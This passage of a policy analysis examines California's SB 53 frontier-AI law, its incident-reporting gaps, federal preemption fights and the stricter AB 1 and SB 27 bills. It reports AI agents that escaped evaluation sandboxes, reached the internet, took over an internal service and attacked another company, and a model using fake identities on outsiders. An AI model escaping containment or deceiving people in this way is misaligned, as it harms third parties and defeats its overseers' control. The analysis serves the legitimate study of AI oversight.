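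The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion appears only in the deception clause, and "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. Applying it to the agents that reached the internet in May would be even harder, because some of them were in training runs and had tasks unrelated to hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

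Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, but the law does not specify what to compare the risk with. A reasonable official could decide either way. The agents gained administrator-level access to another company's systems, which suggests that a model with a more destructive aim could do great damage, but they used that access to look for clues about a test, which suggests a much smaller danger.

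The state decided the attack was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not go through the four categories. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

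OpenAI's witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, was more cautious. He said loss of control has both technical and legal meanings, and that he could not give a legal classification until the company finished its investigation. In December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who authored AB 1, called it "unclear" whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold. Her description is more accurate than the state's, because although the attack fairly clearly falls outside the first three categories, OES has not publicly explained why it falls outside the fourth.

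### Other events the definition leaves out

The same definition would miss several events the state would presumably want to know about. If a foreign government copied the weights of a frontier model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft unless someone died or was injured, which might not happen until years later.

The deception category covers only deception of the developer. It does not cover the fake identities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used in the UK AI Security Institute's test, because they targeted outsiders, even though such tactics may be dangerous. The intrusions in Anthropic's own evaluations do not qualify either, because they caused no reported injury and resulted from a configuration mistake rather than deception of the company.

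The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, encourages developers to report incidents with models below the compute threshold but does not require it. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model. She asked whether the threshold was still set at the right level now that less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

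A more basic problem with the 24-hour rule is that it may not cover a danger discovered before anyone is hurt. The committee's analysis gives the example of a developer that detects its model has helped someone build a biological weapon and immediately tells the police. But the rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm that has already happened. If no one has been hurt yet, the case seems to fit none of the four, unless the model has also deceived the developer. A responsible company would surely call the police anyway, but SB 53, read literally, would not require it to.

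This also undercuts the committee's stated purpose for incident reporting, which was to identify and mitigate potential harms before they became catastrophes. Although the first accident that injures someone could still warn of a larger one, a near miss that injures nobody would usually go unreported.

### The first year in force

OES opened a secure portal for reports from developers and the public. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether OES had received any reports. He replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, then said the OpenAI attack had not met the threshold. He did not say whether any reports had arrived, and Bauer-Kahan did not press him.

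Snow acknowledged that the state had learned of the summer's incidents from voluntary public disclosures, not legally required reports. The state's cybersecurity center briefed frontier developers on their obligations under SB 53 only after those incidents. Although the law had already taken effect, the center was still writing procedures for responding to such events.

Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees the law, told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. Her uncertainty suggests how confidential the system is. Incident reports, whistleblower reports to the attorney general and summaries of internal risk are all exempt from the state's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, OES must send the Legislature and governor an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower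 reports. If there have been only a few incidents or reports, anonymized totals may not reveal much.

Outsiders can at least check the published documents. Anthropic said in its letter that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted approaches similar to its own safety policy and detailed model reports. SB 53 lets a developer meet the transparency report requirement by including the required information in such a report. So in its first year, the law probably did more to keep the leading companies publishing than to make them start.

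SB 53 has not stopped AI companies from weakening their safety promises. KQED reported in July that, according to the Future of Life Institute's safety index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. Anthropic had told legislators that SB 53 would protect companies from pressure to cut back on safety. The law does not forbid a company to lower its own standards, but if the promise was part of its framework, the company must publish and explain the change, so critics and lawmakers can respond.

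METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report suggested that readers can miss important information even when a developer publishes a long report. SB 53 permits redactions for security and trade secrets, so lawmakers who rely on published documents may miss such information too.

**Enforcement.** Mission Local reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. His office had also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

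Bonta could use SB 53 without proving that the attack was a critical safety incident, because a large developer also violates the law by failing to follow its own framework, which must cover security and the risk of models evading oversight. He could therefore compare what OpenAI had promised with how it responded to the warnings of May, June and early July.

The outside investigation will not settle that question. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated the problem. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May. The law's most useful provision for this case may be one unrelated to incident reports, but someone with the power to demand documents has to enforce it.

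Voluntary disclosure also had gaps. Mission Local noted that Reuters had tied OpenAI to another attack in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack, and SB 53 did not cover it. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan had said the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful to the state than anything SB 53 would produce. That may have been true of the attacks the companies chose to describe, but the state cannot rely on them to disclose every attack.

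On 27 October, the committee held an *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*. Lawmakers questioned company executives and other experts about cases in which developers had lost control of AI agents, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026), in Abridged, a news site of the Sacramento public broadcaster PBS KVIE. Bauer-Kahan said it was unacceptable to put models "into the wild, and then accept the consequences". She promised a comprehensive package of bills once the Legislature returned, and lawmakers asked the companies to help write them.

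Anthropic had written to Newsom earlier that month that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks, Leathley reported, citing Politico. A year earlier, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of prescriptive technical mandates. Its new position suggests that at least one large developer no longer considered disclosure enough.

In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a long report on how to carry out SB 53. The report treats the law as an answer to the evidence dilemma. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and has them disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government then checks the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules.

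Scott Singer, the report's lead writer, and his coauthors concluded that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement. They thought the early decisions about which companies to cover, how much detail to require in frameworks and how to sort incident reports would shape California's approach for years. They still considered SB 53 a critical first step.

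Several of them had helped create the approach they were assessing. Singer was a lead writer of the Working Group's report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of the group's leaders. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another coauthor now works at OES. Because they had reason to defend the law, their admission that it needs better incident reporting is more persuasive than their praise.

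Under the report's theory, SB 53 was supposed to generate evidence for the next law, but on incidents it did not work that way in its first year. The evidence that led to the December bills came mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and the investigators OpenAI invited in, and SB 53 had not clearly required any of them to publish it.

### Too early or too narrow?

The argument that lawmakers acted too early is that they had to guess what the first serious incident would look like, and the reporting rule they wrote did not clearly cover it. They expected that a model might deceive its developer, but not a stranger on the internet, and they tied the rule to a compute threshold that did not cover one of the models in Anthropic's incidents. Someone drafting the law in August 2026 would have known to address both cases. On this view, the state spent a year setting up a reporting system for the wrong events,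 and some Californians may have assumed that it would cover incidents like these.

But the text of SB 53 shows that lawmakers had anticipated the danger rather well. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade control. Its framework requirement covers models that get around oversight during internal use, which is close to what happened at OpenAI. Lawmakers had also seen at least one version of the incident rule that depended less on actual harm. The gap therefore arose mainly because they had narrowed the harm threshold to meet opposition, not because they had failed to imagine the attack. They could have written the broader rule in 2025, though waiting another year might have made the danger clearer to them.

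The Working Group had recommended starting with a narrow rule, which is defensible because an office still writing its procedures in August might have struggled with hundreds of trivial reports. A duty to report each failed attempt to reach the internet could have added a great deal of work. But a duty to report every attack by a model on outsiders would have added little, since the public record for 2026 contains only about half a dozen such incidents.

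Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because the bill covered some failures of a developer's controls even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the failure demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, as SB 1047 also required. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that now cosponsors AB 1, argued that SB 1047 would have let the state begin work on mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent loss of control. Both men had worked to pass SB 1047, so they have an interest in defending it.

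A broader rule would have helped only if a report had reached the state in time. OpenAI staff noticed by 26 May that agents had reached the internet. If SB 53 had required companies to report any loss of control within 15 days, OpenAI would have had to report this by 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face began. The more serious discovery, that agents had taken over an internal service, came on 5 July. A report on that would not have been due until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. With a 24-hour deadline, such as AB 1 would set, it would have been due on 6 July, five days before the attack began.

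Even then, OES could have asked questions and passed the report to other agencies, but SB 53 gave it no power to stop the tests. Officials would also have needed enough expertise to see why the report mattered. OpenAI's own staff had more information than any report would have contained, and they let the evaluations resume on 7 July.

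## Whether California or Congress should make the rules

Under SB 53, developers report AI incidents to the state office that also plans for earthquakes and wildfires. Someone who takes the danger of frontier models seriously can still doubt that a state agency should do this job. Many opponents of California's bills wanted Congress to write the rules, and several supporters agree that federal rules would be better. The two sides disagree about what a state should do when Congress has not passed comparable rules.

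### The case for federal rules

A developer usually trains one model and sells it in every state, so a California rule that changes the model changes it for Ohio too. If other states write different rules, the developer has to satisfy all of them. In April 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce agreed that AI development should be safe, but argued that the federal government was already dealing with the issue and that SB 1047 would add confusion to an "already-fragmenting AI regulatory landscape". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had made the same case in February in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*. It called for national standards that would stop states from creating their own, and worried that other states would follow California's lead and leave the country with fragmented rules.

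President Trump gave a similar reason in his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from the attorney general, quotes his complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which he thought hurt start-ups most. That worry is fair for state AI laws that cover ordinary businesses, but it hardly applies to SB 53, whose heavier duties fall only on large developers.

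The national security argument is better suited to frontier models. The federal government has the intelligence services, weapons laboratories and classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon, while a state tester may not be allowed to know what a dangerous answer looks like. OpenAI used this argument against SB 1047. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. The argument is strong against a state that wants to test or license models itself, but weaker against SB 53, because a state doesn't need classified knowledge to make a company publish its safety plan and report its accidents.

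Harm also crosses state lines. OpenAI is in San Francisco, and the company its agents attacked is in New York. California collects much of the tax revenue from AI, but the victims of an accident may live anywhere, so the state could regulate too little as easily as too much.

California's rules also raise a question of consent, because about seven in eight Americans live outside the state and cannot vote its legislators out. They may also dislike how the state makes rules. Senator Scott Wiener himself complained in July 2025 that California legislates "for the worst case scenario", according to the transcript in Capitol Weekly's *Senator Scott Wiener* (2025). He was talking about building permits, and an incident report is a much smaller burden than a blocked apartment building. But a Texan could reasonably ask why California's worst-case approach should govern a product sold in Texas.

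### Waiting for Congress

In the same speech, Wiener agreed that federal rules would be preferable and that the country should try to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but he didn't expect Congress to act: "if you think that's going to happen, I have a bridge to sell you". He cited its inaction on data privacy and social media and its failure to pass a net neutrality law. He overstated his case on deepfakes, since Trump had signed a law two months earlier against publishing non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones.

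Events have supported Wiener's doubts about federal action. ITIF had called those doubts wrong, citing the Biden administration's executive order on AI, its new AI Safety Institute and the safety standards that a federal agency was drafting. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and Congress had still passed no frontier safety law by December 2026. A program created by executive order is a poor substitute for a statute because the next president can end it.

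The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to drop it after a compromise failed. Even so, Congress had a clear chance to stop the states and declined it. An opponent might argue that Congress's inaction is itself a decision to leave AI alone, but the vote makes that hard to believe.

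Anthropic reasoned much as Wiener did when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The company said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that powerful AI would arrive whether or not Washington had reached agreement. It thought the choice was between careful rules now and hasty ones later. That reasoning will not persuade anyone who expects AI to progress slowly. SB 53 partly accommodates Anthropic's preference for federal rules by letting the state accept compliance with a suitable federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.

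Supporters of state action also cite California's record on cars and privacy. The state regulated tailpipe emissions before the federal government did. In 1967 Congress barred other states from setting their own standards for new cars but let California seek permission to go further. It later allowed other states to copy California's standards, so carmakers faced two sets of rules instead of fifty. This model is attractive for AI, but it relied on permission from Congress that can be withdrawn. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions revoking the approvals for some of the state's newest vehicle rules, and California sued.

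The privacy example is less encouraging than Wiener made it sound. Many states passed privacy laws after California did in 2018, but Congress did not. In 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that a bipartisan privacy bill would not guarantee the protections Californians already had, and the bill never reached a floor vote. So a state law can be a model for a national one, but it can also lead the state's members of Congress to oppose a national law that might weaken its protections.

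### New York, Illinois and the patchwork

If the patchwork argument is right, the problems it predicts should appear once several states have frontier laws, and by mid-2026 three did. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump's order. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reported in June that states were increasingly doing what the president had warned them against. Illinois followed on 6 July. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported that the state's governor, JB Pritzker, said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling.

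Lawyers disagreed about the effect of the Illinois law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, said it added to an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, called the three laws "substantially harmonized" and thought they had created a national standard in practice.

Both descriptions are defensible because the laws share a basic design of published safety plans and incident reports but differ in details. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives 15 days. Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each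 other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

None of these differences forces a company to break one state's law to obey another's. A company can meet New York's deadline everywhere and show its Illinois audit to anyone who asks. The cost of having several laws therefore depends on how much of the work a company can reuse. Suppose testing models and writing a safety plan costs $10 million a year, and each state's forms and lawyers cost another $500,000. If the states' laws were similar enough for a company to do the testing and planning once, three laws would cost $11.5 million a year and fifty would cost $35 million. If the company had to redo that work for each state, fifty laws would cost $525 million. These figures are invented, but they show that the number of states matters much less than how similar their laws are.

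So far states have mostly copied one another, but audits could change that. California became the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to set up a system of state-recognized AI auditing, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). If those states approve different auditors or criteria, a developer may have to pay for the same audit more than once. The stricter proposals introduced in Sacramento in December 2026 would also move California's rules away from those of Connecticut and Virginia.

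Harmonizing state laws doesn't resolve the objection about consent, and may strengthen it. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty reported. Large developers are unlikely to give up that many customers, so the three legislatures can in effect set the rules for the whole country.

### What the Constitution allows

A state may regulate a business within its borders unless the Constitution or a valid federal law prevents it. Opponents of state AI laws rely mainly on federal preemption, on limits to state control of interstate commerce, and on free speech.

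Federal preemption follows from the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail over state law. Congress can displace state rules explicitly, or a court can infer that Congress meant to, for example because a company cannot obey both laws. Either way, preemption requires a federal law. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* points out that an executive order does not preempt anything by itself, and that the administration was left relying on fragile or untested legal theories.

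The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden that commerce too heavily. In the most relevant recent case, decided in 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling meat from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although nearly all the pork came from farms in other states. A state law can therefore have large effects in other states and still be valid. SB 53 treats developers the same wherever they are based, and most of those it burdens are Californian, so a challenge on this ground looks weak. The challenge would look stronger if two states' rules conflicted.

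Free speech is a more serious problem for a law built on disclosure. Manatt reported that the Justice Department was considering challenging both Colorado's AI law and SB 53 on the ground that such requirements compel speech. Courts generally let governments require plain factual statements about a product, such as the ingredients in food. They are less tolerant when a company has to give its views on a contested subject. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centers post notices about state services. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

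SB 53 falls somewhere between these cases because it covers both plain facts, such as a model's release date, and matters of judgment, such as how a company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe. An account of that judgment resembles a platform's account of what it considers hateful. But testing models for biological weapons risks has little to do with political controversy, and a court might treat the account as technical information about a product. Even if a court struck down the requirement to publish frameworks, the incident reports would be easier to defend, because they describe events and go confidentially to a regulator.

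### The executive branch's campaign

Trump signed his order on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The attorney general created the task force on 9 January.

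The task force cannot suspend a state law. According to a Baker Botts analysis on Mondaq, the Commerce Department identifies a law and refers it to the Justice Department, which sues, and a court then has to grant an injunction. Commerce was supposed to publish its review of state laws by 11 March.

Wiener, who was then running for Congress, called it "absurd" for Washington to refuse to regulate AI and also tell states not to, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He thought SB 53 would make a good national standard. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

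The first fight was over Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. The department argued that the law violated equal protection by requiring discrimination based on race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement. EPIC complained that it dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

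The administration thus got much of what it wanted without winning a ruling, though it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. We can infer little from the case about how SB 53 would fare, because an equal protection claim has no obvious application to a law about bioweapons and runaway models. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November review of the year's federal moves mentions the Colorado suit but none against California.

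On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement also carries less legal weight than a regulation, and California's SB 53 does not dictate a model's outputs, so the law might remain mostly intact even if the commission's theory succeeded.

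WilmerHale reported that executives of leading AI companies met Trump at the end of September and endorsed a federal approach that favored self-regulation over government oversight. This weakens the industry's claim that it objects only to state regulation, not to federal regulation. But the evidence is mixed, because OpenAI had asked California the month before to strengthen SB 53.

### Preemption bills in Congress

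Only Congress can settle the question permanently. In March the White House sent it a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Industry, civil society and labor groups all found reasons to oppose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

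Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues returned on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Wiener hoped a state law could serve as a draft for a federal one, and the bill shows that it can. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the same compute threshold as SB 53, nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. But the federal version is stricter in several ways.

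| Provision | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over 36 months |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Required for large developers |
| Loss of control | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Reportable, with no mention of injury |
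| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Commerce secretary can suspend its development or use |

If the bill's text matches the summary on loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under the federal law. The largest developers would also need a federally licensed outside body to continually judge whether their precautions were adequate. If that body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary. The secretary could then halt work on the model provisionally for 45 days or, after a formal finding, for 90 days, and could renew the order only with a new finding.

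In return, states would lose the power to impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause, so the word "new" does not appear to exempt laws already in force. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI and their protections for children. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside the three listed subjects.

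Someone who cares mainly about safety might therefore accept the trade. But the bill makes the secretary's order the only way any federal official can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. If a secretary serving a president hostile to regulation declined to act, no other federal agency could step in. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue over violations, which would provide some protection against lax federal enforcement, but they could not use the emergency power to order a halt.

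LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 dies, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

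In a summary published on 19 November, Trahan calls for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. The July version set a maximum in the subjects it covered. A floor would let California keep any rule stricter than the federal one, but it would do less for companies that want a single national standard. Somebody would also have to decide which laws count as stricter, which could be hard if a state required faster incident reports than the federal law but exempted more developers.

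Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but sees a chance of a federal standard. Trump could still veto a bill that lets states go further than that standard, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Unless Congress passes a law or a court intervenes, SB 53 stays in force and California's legislators can strengthen it.

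## The stricter bills introduced in December 2026

SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage danger, but it gives the state little power to check the explanation and none to stop a dangerous test. Lawmakers introduced bills on 7 December 2026 that would change both. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would put outside evaluators in the largest AI companies and let the state issue emergency orders. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would also limit how fast those companies can improve their models.

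The incidents of 2026 are better evidence for AB 1 than for SB 27. They showed that developers can lose control of AI agents and take days to notice. Outside checks might help with that, but the incidents did not show that slower development would prevent such accidents. The case for SB 27 depends more on a forecast that AI systems will soon take over the research that produces their successors.

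### From optional audits to required oversight

Newsom signed two AI auditing bills in September 2026. Webster (2026), in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*, had reported in June that lawmakers were promoting them together. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organizations. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explained that an early version applied its standards to audits that other state laws require.

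The two laws would create a supply of approved auditors, but California would still not require frontier developers, the companies that most need checking, to hire one.

Newsom's executive order of 18 September gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 December 2027 to set up the auditor registry. The order also directed the agency to study four stronger measures. The first would require large developers to host verification organizations in their laboratories for periodic audits. The second would require those organizations to verify the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The third would require frontier models to have a "kill switch", with outsiders checking regularly that it works. The fourth would widen the state's definition of a critical safety incident to cover the losses of control that companies had recently reported.

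The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and went further than the order had asked. According to the governor's summary, it recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under these recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. The cap was not one of the four measures in the order.

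The governor's office calls that last recommendation a "power to cap", which officials could choose not to use. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said the report included a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The December bills include both approaches, since SB 27 would let the state adjust its limits and McNerney has proposed a moratorium.

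Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on the report, said that a frontier developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than the developer's models do. One weakness in the plan is that auditors can't enforce baseline standards until someone writes them. A food inspector knows how cold a refrigerator should be, but AI evaluators have no comparable standard for how much deception or hacking ability makes a model unsafe.

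### Newsom's change of course

Newsom's administration was now recommending stronger versions of measures he had rejected. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that the governor had vetoed tougher rules two years earlier. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits and a way to shut models down, but the attorney general would have needed a court order to stop a developer. The November report recommends ongoing oversight and giving the state itself a shutdown power.

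Newsom can fairly say that the evidence has changed since 2024, when he asked for empirical evidence of where AI was heading. His September order cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons, agents that defeated their developers' security, and calls from within the industry for stricter rules. The new recommendations also address one of his objections to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, because the baseline standards would apply to every AI company.

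Newsom's record is harder to defend on timing. SB 1047's audits and incident reports would have produced some of the evidence he said was missing, and its main fines would have applied from January 2026, six months before the attack on Hugging Face. He also leaves office in January 2027, so he will not have to enforce what his agency has recommended. Newsroom America reported that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on third-party audits of frontier AI, urged him to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers.

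### AB 1 and the embedded evaluators

AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 and add enforcement. The table compares SB 53 with AB 1 as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Mowshowitz describe it.

| Provision | SB 53 | AB 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
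| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Risk assessment before internal use | Not required | Required |
| Outside oversight | None required | State-assigned embedded evaluators at large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | The Office of Emergency Services (OES) can issue them |
| Recursive self-improvement | Not listed as a catastrophic risk | Treated as a catastrophic risk |

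Washenko (2026) noted in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the lower compute threshold would bring in more companies. The law would also cover some less capable models, which matters because one of the models in Anthropic's incidents fell outside SB 53. But a tenfold lower threshold would also cover more harmless models, and some of the duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its size.

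**Assessment before internal use.** Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so AB 1 is right to require an assessment before a company uses a model internally. But those agents attacked during an evaluation of their hacking ability, and a law that requires more testing could lead to more such accidents unless the tests are well contained. An assessment before internal use may also come too late to prevent accidents during training. Some of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during training in May. The November report's recommendations, which include verified containment plans and checks at every stage, cover these cases better than a single assessment would.

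An embedded evaluator would work inside the company and see problems as they arise, but would not be responsible for finishing a product. An evaluator who answered to the state might have objected, or told OES, when OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations in July despite the warning signs. OES might not have acted, but a second opinion would have been useful then.

The main objection is that evaluators may not stay independent. An auditor that a company hires can lose the contract after a harsh report. AB 1 reduces this problem by having the state assign the evaluators, but evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers for years may still come to see things the engineers' way, and some may hope to work for the company later. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and it moves them to new sites after some years.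 California could also rotate its evaluators and limit how soon they can take a job at a developer.

There may also be too few qualified evaluators. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits while lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. Those governments would recruit from the same small field as AI companies, which can pay much more. If the state cannot find good evaluators, it will get the false sense of security that Newsom warned about in 2024.

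Still, the alternative is the system used in the 2026 investigations, in which OpenAI and Anthropic set the terms for METR's work. Even an imperfect evaluator with legal rights of access could examine what the company would prefer it not to see.

**Faster reports.** The trade associations' earlier complaint that a company may not know all the facts in time is stronger against a 24-hour deadline. Lawmakers can address it by asking for a short first notice that the company can correct later. A more serious limit is that a deadline doesn't help with incidents nobody has noticed, so the shorter deadline would be most useful for early warning signs that a company's staff have already seen.

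AB 1 would let OES issue emergency orders requiring a developer to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one. Coverage of the November recommendations, such as LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), focused on stopping products. To be useful, the power would also have to cover models inside the company, and no order can recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

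An office that acts within hours will sometimes be wrong. Suppose OES receives 100 alarming reports and only one is a real emergency. If officials recognize a real emergency 90% of the time and mistake 5% of the other reports for one, they will issue about six orders, of which only about 15% will be justified. These numbers are invented, but they show that even careful officials would mostly act on false alarms if real emergencies were rare. A mistaken order is tolerable if it stops one experiment for a day, but much less so if it shuts down a model that hospitals and banks are using. The best way to address this problem is to match the order to the evidence, starting with a demand for information or a pause in one test.

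OES would also need people who can tell the difference. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would create a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. This is sensible if the state can staff the center before the state needs to use the power.

### SB 27 and the speed of development

Becker wants to slow the race between developers. "It's just moving too fast," White quotes the senator as saying. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Becker, argued that competition keeps companies from using even the safety practices they already have, because none will risk falling behind. Supporters of SB 1047 made much the same argument about safety tests. This is the best argument for a legal limit on the speed of AI development.

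Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*, written for the AI Futures Project. They support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors, so their criticisms of it are especially credible. The bill's limits would apply to a "very large frontier developer", one that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets five companies.

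The bill would cap the share of computing power that these developers can use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It does not yet specify the percentage.

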